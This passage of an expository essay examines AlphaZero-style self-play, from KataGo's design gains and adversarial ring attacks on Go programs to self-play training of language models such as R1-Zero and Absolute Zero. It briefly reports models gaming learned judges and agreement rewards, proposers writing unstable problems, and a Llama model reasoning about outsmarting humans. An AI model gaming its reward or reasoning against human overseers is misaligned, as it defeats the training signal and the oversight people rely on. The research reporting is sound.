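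Convolution is a harder case. It assumes that a pattern means roughly the same thing wherever it appears, which is mostly true in Go, so it partly reflects knowledge of the task. But the assumption is very general, and Silver and colleagues kept the same structure for chess, where the assumption is less accurate. The symmetries are plainly task knowledge, but AlphaZero did not use them and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero had played about four times as many training games by then, so the symmetries may well have saved training time, but they were not necessary to reach that level.

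Marcus also argued that if a small set of built-in parts is enough for Go, chess and shogi, we can safely conclude only that it is enough for similar two-player games with no hidden information, no chance and a clear winner. He conceded that his case for building more knowledge into AI was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because no one had systematically tested which kinds of knowledge help across many problems.

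### Paying for the design once

AlphaZero's learning method may have taken years of human work, but people did not have to repeat that work for every game. A chess program like Stockfish has handmade terms for king safety, pawn structure and pairs of bishops, special rules for which lines of play to cut short, a library of openings, and tables of perfect endgame play. AlphaZero uses none of these, and almost none of them would help anyone write a Go program.

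*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls what AlphaZero does a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games." The same method can be used for each game, but AlphaZero has to be trained again to learn a new one, which takes a lot of computing but little human work.

MuZero extended AlphaZero's method from three games to sixty. In 2018, Marcus predicted that a system handling both Atari games and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. He was half right, since MuZero has more parts than AlphaZero, but its engineers gave it less information about each game. He had also objected that AlphaZero relied entirely on programmers for the rules, but MuZero's search no longer needed those rules.

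The method still had limits that only more design could remove. The 2019 version of MuZero did not handle games with hidden information, such as poker, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for later work. So it is more accurate to say that people did the design work once for each broad class of problems. This is still much less work than in Etzioni's picture, in which every new task takes extensive human effort.

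### How much did better design save?

Open copies of AlphaZero let researchers outside DeepMind measure how much further design helped. The most informative is KataGo, a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reported that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors. That is 1.4 processor-years, roughly one-fiftieth of the 74 or so that ELF used. In three 400-game matches against ELF under different time settings, KataGo won between 239 and 254 games per match. It was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had been training for years.

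To find where the saving came from, Wu removed one group of changes at a time and retrained the program for about two days. The last column shows how many times as long each reduced version took to reach the same strength.

| Change | What it does | Scope | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Searches a quarter of the moves thoroughly and the rest quickly | General | 1.37× |
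| Forced exploration | Gives unusual moves a fair trial, then removes the failures from the training targets | General | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Feeds summaries of the whole board into layers that otherwise see local patterns | General | 1.60× |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | General | 1.30× |
| Ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point, and the final margin | Go-specific | 1.65× |
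| Handmade Go features | Tells the network about ladders, safe territory and liberties (the empty points next to a group) | Go-specific | 1.55× |

Mixed search lengths solve a problem in AlphaZero's training loop. A whole game produces only one result for the network to learn from, so quick searches help by allowing more games. But a quick search barely improves on the network's first guess, so the network learns little from it about choosing moves. Wu's program mixes thorough searches, initially 600 simulations, with quick ones, initially 100, and trains only on the positions it searched thoroughly. This gives it more game results while keeping good move targets.

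Predicting ownership helps the network locate its mistakes. Suppose the program loses because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, so the network may need many games to find it. If the network has also predicted who would own each point, the errors are concentrated in that corner.

Multiplying the factors gives about 3.6 for the four general changes, 2.6 for the two Go-specific ones, and 9.1 for all six. On a logarithmic scale, the general changes account for about 57 percent of the measured saving. The factors are approximate, and multiplying them assumes that the changes work independently. They leave more than a factor of five unexplained. Wu suspected that part of this gap arose because several of the changes become more valuable in longer runs, and that the rest came from differences in hardware and implementation.

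The division also depends on whether the ownership targets count as a general change. They are specific to Go, but Wu drew a general principle from them, that a network predicting a result made up of smaller results should also be trained to predict the smaller ones. If the targets count as general, the general share rises to a factor of 5.9, leaving only the 1.55 for the handmade features and a few minor Go-specific shortcuts as task knowledge. Without those, training would have taken about 50% longer. Wu's summary was that AlphaZero succeeds without such features but is "far from obsoleting them."

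Marcus had also argued that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size, while a person could play on it right away. A single KataGo network can play on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 and under several versions of the rules. Wu designed this flexibility by building the network to accept different boards and rules and varying them during training.

### The bitter lesson

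Sutton (2019) would see the history of these programs as another case of the pattern he described in *The Bitter Lesson*. He called general methods that use more computation "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin." In his account, when researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, it always helps at first and is satisfying. Later, progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from people who scale up search and learning instead. He thought researchers keep repeating this mistake partly because they plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing.

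Nielsen objected that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson doesn't tell a researcher what to do now. Wu's measurements allow a rough estimate for Go. If the price of computing halves every two years, the Go-specific changes, worth a factor of 2.6 in computation, would give a program a lead of less than three years over one without them. Extra computation can quickly outweigh such a lead. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks had more than 15,000 processor-days of training, about 29 times as much as the run that beat ELF.

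By the same calculation, though, the four general changes were equivalent to almost four years of falling computing prices, and KataGo's full advantage over ELF was equivalent to about eleven. The gains from computing power and from good design of the learning method multiplied each other.

Nielsen also pointed to problems where human understanding has contributed more than hardware. In factoring large numbers, for example, better algorithms have helped far more than faster chips. He quoted Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thought the lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to express mathematically. This fits Go, whose experts could never write down how they judge a position, and it explains why building symmetries into a network still helps in physics. The economist Brad DeLong accepts the lesson for the past but asks, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025),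 which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the same approach to work.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the lesson more bluntly within a week of its publication. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that the human work had only moved. Convolution, the basis of deep learning's success with images, builds in the human idea that an object looks the same wherever it appears, and for most problems a person still has to design a suitable network and training procedure. He also objected that people can learn from a handful of examples, while networks need enormous datasets and computing budgets that only large companies can afford. He expected the slowing improvement of chips to make this worse.

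Brooks's description of this kind of training as expensive was fair for AlphaZero. KataGo then made it far cheaper through the kind of human ingenuity he was defending. He is also right that human work moved, but it moved from features that help only a chess program to improvements in self-play, which can help with every game that uses it. Sutton's argument is about task-specific work such as the chess features. It gives good reason to expect that built-in task knowledge will keep losing value as computing gets cheaper, but it does not imply that people can stop designing learning methods, because the general methods he praises are human designs too.

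## How complete is the skill that self-play produces?

A program trained by self-play only has to beat copies of itself. If all the copies share a weakness, the training games may never expose it. The program can then become superhuman and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Researchers have found such mistakes by training other programs to beat strong Go programs, and by applying AlphaZero's method to simple games whose winning moves are known.

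### Beating KataGo with bad Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues described an attack on KataGo, the efficient successor to AlphaZero. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their attacker trained much as AlphaZero does, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random weights, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest one with more and more search.

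The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by leaving stray stones in KataGo's territory and getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules still favored the attacker. Human players would normally count those stones as dead, so these wins are weak evidence of a gap in KataGo's skill. After the team added a handwritten rule about when KataGo may pass, which is a small piece of task knowledge, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

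A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a much more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped chain of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network predicts a win with over 99 percent confidence, and that confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

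| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

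The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. It must therefore be exploiting a particular mistake KataGo makes rather than playing a stronger game.

People can exploit the same mistake. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's program FineArt.

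### Can training remove the weakness?

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a defense that stops known attacks may still fail against new ones.

| Defense | Human work | Wins by earlier attackers | Wins by new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start some self-play games from ring positions | Task knowledge: people wrote the positions by hand | 0% | 56% at 65,536 simulations |
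| Train attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds | Learning method | A few percent | 42% at 65,536 simulations |
| Replace convolution with a vision transformer | Learning method | 2.5% at 512 simulations | 78% at 65,536 simulations |

KataGo's training run began using the first defense in December 2022. At first, 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from ring positions, and the share grew as online players found new kinds of ring. A year later, a new attacker still won 65 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations. *Beyond the Board*, from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the same attacker won 27 percent at 65,536 simulations. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker then achieved the 56 percent win rate shown in the table.

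One new attack, which did not use a ring, won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

The second defense needs no knowledge of Go, because the attackers find the weaknesses themselves. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them, which limited how many it could train on. The attackers in all nine rounds used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the program had to learn to handle each variation separately. The defender did become harder to beat. A separately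 trained attacker won 81 percent of games against the final version at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096.

The third defense tested an explanation that KataGo's developer had proposed. Because convolution favors local patterns, the network might judge the safety of stones by a calculation that fails for large groups. In a vision transformer, every point can exchange information directly with every other. The team's transformer program still lost to rings, but it was also a weaker player. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as "just shy of superhuman".

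Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play itself, since a program that meets only opponents like itself may explore too little. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later trained two networks on a million games between strong human players instead. They then had each network play the original attacker from positions that already contained rings. The purely convolutional network lost 70 percent of these games, and the one that mixed convolution with transformer layers lost 24 percent. Since the convolutional network failed even though it had learned from human games, self-play cannot be the only source of the error. Perhaps rings are too rare in both human and self-play games. The mixed network is a promising change to the learning method, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, which is the test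 that every earlier defense failed.

### Nim and the parity problem

No one knows the best move in every Go position, so researchers can find KataGo's mistakes only by beating it or analyzing its games. Nim has a complete solution. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps, as many as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and marks each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

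| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result, binary 010, is 2. Mathematicians call it the nim-sum and the operation exclusive-or, written 3 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 5 = 2. A player who faces any nim-sum except 0 can win by leaving 0. Here only the twos column is odd, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column, so the winning move cuts the 3 to 1. The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5, where every column is even. Any move changes a single heap and so makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make every column even again. An empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps leaving 0 eventually takes the last counter.

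Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, which started with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. Their title refers to games in which both players have the same moves available, unlike chess, where only White can move the white pieces. A theorem shows that any position in a finite game of this kind, if the last player to move wins, is equivalent to a Nim heap. The value output of their network became much less accurate as the board grew:

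| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions where the network forecast the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the network's choice of moves was almost random too. Three opening moves win that game, but the program did not settle on any of them after more than 4 million simulations, over six times the number of positions in the game.

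Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every position. Their five-heap Nim program gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9 percent. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4 percent to cutting the 9 to 1, which loses. The winning move cuts the 9 to 2, because the two 5s cancel and 1 ⊕ 3 = 2. Running 4 million simulations did not correct the mistake.

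Networks have trouble learning from examples whether a count is odd or even (its parity). Training strengthens, in small steps, whatever features go along with winning. In Go, part of the board usually gives some clue about who is ahead. In Nim, if one heap is hidden, the others may give no clue, and a single counter can change who is winning. A network that has learned half of the rule therefore predicts the winner hardly better than one that has learned none of it.

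Self-play makes parity harder to learn. Early games are full of mistakes, so the program labels many winning positions as losses, and even a modest share of wrong labels can ruin learning. If the network is guessing, it cannot guide the search, so the training loop has little to improve on.

Zhou and Riis tested this explanation in two experiments with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the network with a lookup table with a separate entry for each position. The table learned the right move in about 80 percent of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. In the second, they kept the network but gave each player separate heaps, so that the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that networks have difficulty learning parity, not that self-play fails in general.

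These were small programs that used at most 100 simulations per move in training, and Zhou and Riis do not rule out that some version of AlphaZero could master Nim. Still, Nim's rules are even shorter than Go's, so a short and exact specification does not guarantee that a program can learn the task from it.

### Repairs that use the answer

*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) proposed showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which have a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 3. The new nim-sum must be 5 ⊕ 3 = 6 whatever the other heaps are, so the player can calculate it from the changed heap alone instead of the whole board. To return it to 0, the player needs to cut a heap so that its old and new sizes also have a nim-sum of 6. Cutting the 4 to 2 works, since 4 ⊕ 2 =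 6.

Riis trained networks to play Nim on a million positions labeled with perfect moves, not through self-play. In every position, the opponent had just moved from a nim-sum of 0. With 20 heaps, a network given only the current position found a winning move about 8 percent of the time, while one also given the previous position came close to 100 percent. People had therefore supplied task knowledge through both the choice of input and the labels.

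*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studied Chomp, a related game in which players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. On two rectangular boards, standard AlphaZero training did not produce one perfect game in 120, and neither did a version that was given the last three positions.

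Adding correct moves from an exact solver to the training worked much better. The program then played all 60 test games perfectly on a 10 × 11 board and 34 of 60 on a 9 × 10 board. From random positions on the larger board, though, it chose a best move only 83 percent of the time. In Connect Four, the same addition raised the share of best moves from 79 to 85 percent but did not produce a perfect game. An exact solver is a very strong form of task knowledge, and none exists for Go.

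### How much do the gaps matter?

Self-taught programs still beat every human in ordinary play. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1, but with a two-stone head start. The rings and Nim don't show that superhuman Go requires human games, but they do show that winning is a poor measure of how much a program understands. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis says that strong performance does not prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

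More search fills some of the gaps with extra computing but no new design. In one six-heap Nim position, the four moves the network ranked highest all lost, but the search found the winning move after 65,536 simulations. More search also lowered the ring attacker's win rate against KataGo, though even 10 million simulations were not enough to make KataGo safe.

People have blind spots too. As far as Wang's team knows, professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for about three years without discovering the ring attack. Comparing KataGo with human players is also a little unfair to KataGo, because no one can practice against an unchanging human champion for millions of games. A person who loses to a trick can adapt before the next game. Even novices can learn to defend against rings from a simple explanation, while KataGo's defenders had to retrain it and still did not remove the weakness.

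## Does the method carry over from games to language models?

Go, chess and shogi suit self-play unusually well. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalize readily, because games are "a very, very unusual thing." Board games meet four conditions that most other problems don't:

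1. A computer can work out exactly what each move does, at almost no cost. Chelsea Finn, who was training robot arms at Berkeley, noted that every self-play success up to then came from a setting like this. Simulated physics leaves out too much about touching surfaces for an arm to learn to screw on a bottle cap.
2. The result is unambiguous. Domingos's counterexample was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose goal was to engage people. Racist insults turned out to engage them best, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.
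3. The moves are limited, so a program's network can give every one a probability.
4. The opponent is always about equally strong. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, said that whatever a program discovers, its opponent immediately uses against it.

A program can learn by playing against itself even in games where some information is hidden. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus, which learned this way, beat four professionals without seeing their cards.

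Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting the conditions, because a program called a verifier can automatically check whether an answer is right.

| Condition | Board games | Mathematics and programming | Essays, advice and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap simulator | The rules | A computer can run the code or do the calculation | None for how readers will react |
| Unambiguous result | Win, loss or draw | The final answer matches, or the code passes its tests | People disagree about quality |
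| Limited moves | At most 362 in Go | Any text at all | Any text at all |
| Equal opponent | A copy of the program | A fixed set of problems, or a model that writes new ones | A model that writes new requests |

Verifiers differ in quality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that AI systems learn from. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Code tests come second, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. They are followed by AI models trained to judge answers, and then by a model's confidence in its own answers. Systems with better signals have improved more, although Chen and colleagues call this a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

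The condition about limited moves is the hardest to meet. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one answer may take thousands of them. A model that started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, would write gibberish and have no correct answers to learn from. Language-model systems avoid this by starting from a base model, which has been trained to predict mostly human-written text. A base model can write plausible attempts at a problem, and some of them are right.

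### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that learned to reason this way. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the simpler one, R1-Zero, as the product of reinforcement learning alone. Training examples normally show a model how a person would solve a problem. R1-Zero saw only questions, and it learned in four steps:

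1. The model writes 16 answers to a question. A fixed template tells it to reason first and then answer.
2. Simple rules score each answer. It earns a reward if the final result matches a reference answer or the code passes its tests, and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
3. The training program compares each score with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
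4. It then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A cap limits each change, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent version of itself.

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, and the four correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

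As in Go, no one marks the individual steps as good or bad. But R1-Zero doesn't use AlphaZero's tree search, and it gets its problems from a fixed collection instead of an opponent. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to evaluate the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks during long training.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Both later scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

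R1-Zero had faults that the rewards did not penalize. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To fix this for R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's own solutions and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. So people edited the reasoning but did not write it from scratch. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly to make a better product.

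| Test | R1-Zero | After training on the edited solutions | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |

The edited solutions made the model much better at following instructions but, at first, much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the small number of examples. Further reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on two of these tests. The cause of R1's gains in programming is harder to identify because its training had several more stages.

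DeepSeek used learned judges for helpfulness and safety because neither has an exact test. It included them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use led the model to game them. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek left proofs out of the training data because proofs written in ordinary language are hard to check.

### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still depended on people for its questions. The project's data included 26,000 mathematics problems, from regional contests to international olympiads, each with a reference answer. Unlike a Go opponent, a fixed collection of problems doesn't get harder as the model improves.

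Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write the problems and solve them. Every problem concerns a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program produces. The model acts as proposer when it writes a program and an input. Python then runs the program, which supplies the correct output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer. Acting as solver, the same model gets one of three puzzles:

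- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

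proposer reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − success rate otherwise

If the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The reward is highest for problems the solver can only just manage, so the proposer takes the place of the equally matched opponent. A problem enters training only if its program runs twice in Python without errors and gives the same output both times. Zhao and colleagues started with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

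A seven-billion-weight coding model trained this way improved its average score on standard human-written coding and mathematics problems from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although it had trained on no mathematics problems. Specialized models scored higher in mathematics, and one trained on 484,000 human-curated examples reached 45.8 percent.

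Most of the benefit came from practice on problems with verified answers, and learning to propose problems mattered less than the design suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in another version of the model, the overall gain fell from 7.0 points to 5.6. The training also had an unwelcome side effect in a model from a different family, Llama, which produced reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

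Other programs can take Python's place. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, which practices on optimization problems it creates and uses a standard optimization program to evaluate the results. It averaged 81.6 percent over six benchmarks without expert-labeled examples, about as good as the best earlier systems. The average was 68.0 percent when a simple right-or-wrong reward replaced its more detailed one.

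R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses no outside judge. One copy of a base model, the challenger, writes questions, and a second copy, the solver, answers each question many times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the solver for matching it. It rewards the challenger more for questions on which the solver's answers partly disagree. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero also penalizes near-duplicate questions and keeps only questions of intermediate difficulty for training.

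The majority answer can be wrong. If six of ten attempts give 12 and four give 15, training pushes the solver toward 12 even if the answer is 15. The method therefore depends on a model that is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of R-Zero on two models, and the results are consistent with this. Huang also led the work on R-Zero, so the tests did not come from a competing group. With Qwen3-8B, R-Zero raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 7.2 to 13.3 percent. With a Llama model that could solve almost none of the problems, accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34 percent. On both models, the average over seven measures, which included conversation and following instructions, fell by more than a point.

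### Why self-play collapses

A language model can propose a broken problem, a risk that doesn't arise in Go because the program can't propose an illegal game. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stability depends more on the rewards or on a filter that keeps broken problems out of training. Like the filter in *Absolute Zero*, theirs admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

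The experiments covered seven configurations on two tasks. In one, the model predicts the output of Python programs. The other uses a tiny language with 15 operations, whose programs always return a single whole number. The solver's reward depends either on whether its answers match the output of the interpreter (the program that runs the code) or on the share of its 16 answers that agree. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails to match a reference answer, which is either the interpreter's output or the proposer's own claimed answer.

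| Solver's judge | Proposer's reference answer | Filter | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | 14% | 53% |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Interpreter | On | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement | Its own claim | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Interpreter | Its own claim | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
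| Agreement | Interpreter | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Agreement | Its own claim | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, every run improved. With it off, every Python run fell almost to zero, whatever the reward.

The method failed in two ways, depending on how answers were rewarded. When the reward was agreement among the solver's answers, the easiest way to raise it was to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, the Python solver's answers agreed almost completely and were almost never correct. At that point they all earned the same reward, so training could no longer correct them. When the interpreter judged the answers, the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays a number, and the solver can't learn from a reference answer that changes between runs.

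The tiny language has no programs of the second kind, and solvers judged by the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter. The result that no reward prevents collapse therefore holds only for Python. Pu and colleagues also call the collapse irreversible, but they never tested whether the model would recover if the filter were turned back on.

Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, a proposer that used the interpreter's answers made the Python model collapse faster than one that used its own claims. Pu and colleagues think that using the interpreter's answers led the proposer to write cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle into a single answer.

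Letting even a small share of failed programs through the filter does harm. The team tested several shares, using agreement as the reward. When 5 percent got through, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its accuracy on the training problems, although its test accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent got through, but it was 0.4 percent when 40 percent did. Scores on a broader test that included other kinds of problems still looked normal at the 40 percent level, so someone watching only the broad average would have missed the collapse.

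The filtered runs show that agreement can be a good enough reward when the problems are sound. But the filter uses the interpreter, so a system can remove this verifier from the reward and still depend on it to decide which problems are sound.

Filtering also doesn't let self-play improve the solver indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems were usable, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored ones. In Go, a program's opponent gets stronger automatically, whereas a proposer has to keep inventing problems that are new, valid and of the right difficulty.

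### Long tasks and tasks without a verifier

An agent's task may take dozens of actions, so a reward given only at the end provides little to learn from. If an agent succeeds 5 percent of the time and attempts a task eight times, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the agent learns nothing from them. MuZero had the same problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the proposer carry out its own task. The proposer explores a simulated environment, announces a goal, reaches it, and marks useful stages along the way. The system saves the state of the environment at each stage and at the end. Because the proposer has reached the goal, the task is guaranteed to be possible, and a program can verify a solver's work by comparing its states with the saved ones. A solver earns a reward of 1 for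 finishing, or two-thirds if it fails but reaches two of three stages. The proposer's main reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and it gets smaller bonuses for marking stages and using a variety of actions.

The method was tested in simulations of household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), and errands across several apps (AppWorld). It was compared with a version of R-Zero adapted to treat the most common final state as the correct one.

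| Environment | Before training | R-Zero | Explorer-Zero | Training on human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.1% | 24.3% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 7.0% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld (larger model) | 25.2% | 47.3% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

On AppWorld, self-play came within three points of training on human-written tasks, which had taken AppWorld's builders five months to produce. Much of the gain came from having the proposer carry out the tasks it wrote. Success was 29.5 percent when the proposer only wrote tasks, 45.8 percent when it also reached the goal, and 59.7 percent with credit for intermediate stages. The human-written tasks still helped, since combining them with self-play gave the best results everywhere.

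Explorer-Zero meets the requirement for an exact simulator only because people built environments that a program can reset and inspect. A program can't reset or inspect a real email account or a business negotiation in the same way.

Huang and colleagues' own system, G-Zero, addresses requests that no program can check, such as advice and creative writing. A proposer writes a request and a short hint. A second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the generator's view of its first answer:

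δ = average over tokens of [log p(token, given the request) − log p(token, given the request and hint)]

If the hint halves the probability of every token in the first answer, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A high δ is supposed to mean that the request was hard and the hint useful. The system subtracts penalties for long hints and repeated requests, then trains the generator to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The system trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because a very high δ may mean that the hint gave away the answer.

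Nothing in this process checks that the second answer is better. A misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one can, and Huang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee depends on such errors being rare. The measured gains are small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 percent for Qwen and from 42.8 to 43.9 percent for Llama. In conversation, the kind of task the method was designed for, Llama improved from 24.1 to 27.9 percent, but Qwen fell from 8.9 to 8.5 percent. Qwen's largest gain, from 7.2 to 12.4 percent, was on the 2025 AIME, where questions do have right answers.

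Chu and colleagues found that both R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two rounds. Their system, J-Zero, trains a judge along with the other models, using pairs of answers for which they assume in advance which is better. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from solved subproblems is better than one written in a single attempt. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds and beat the other systems by an average of 8.0 points on tasks without a verifier. This suggests that improving the judge during training can partly make up for the lack of an unambiguous result, although the assumed ranking will sometimes be wrong.

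### What "zero data" leaves out

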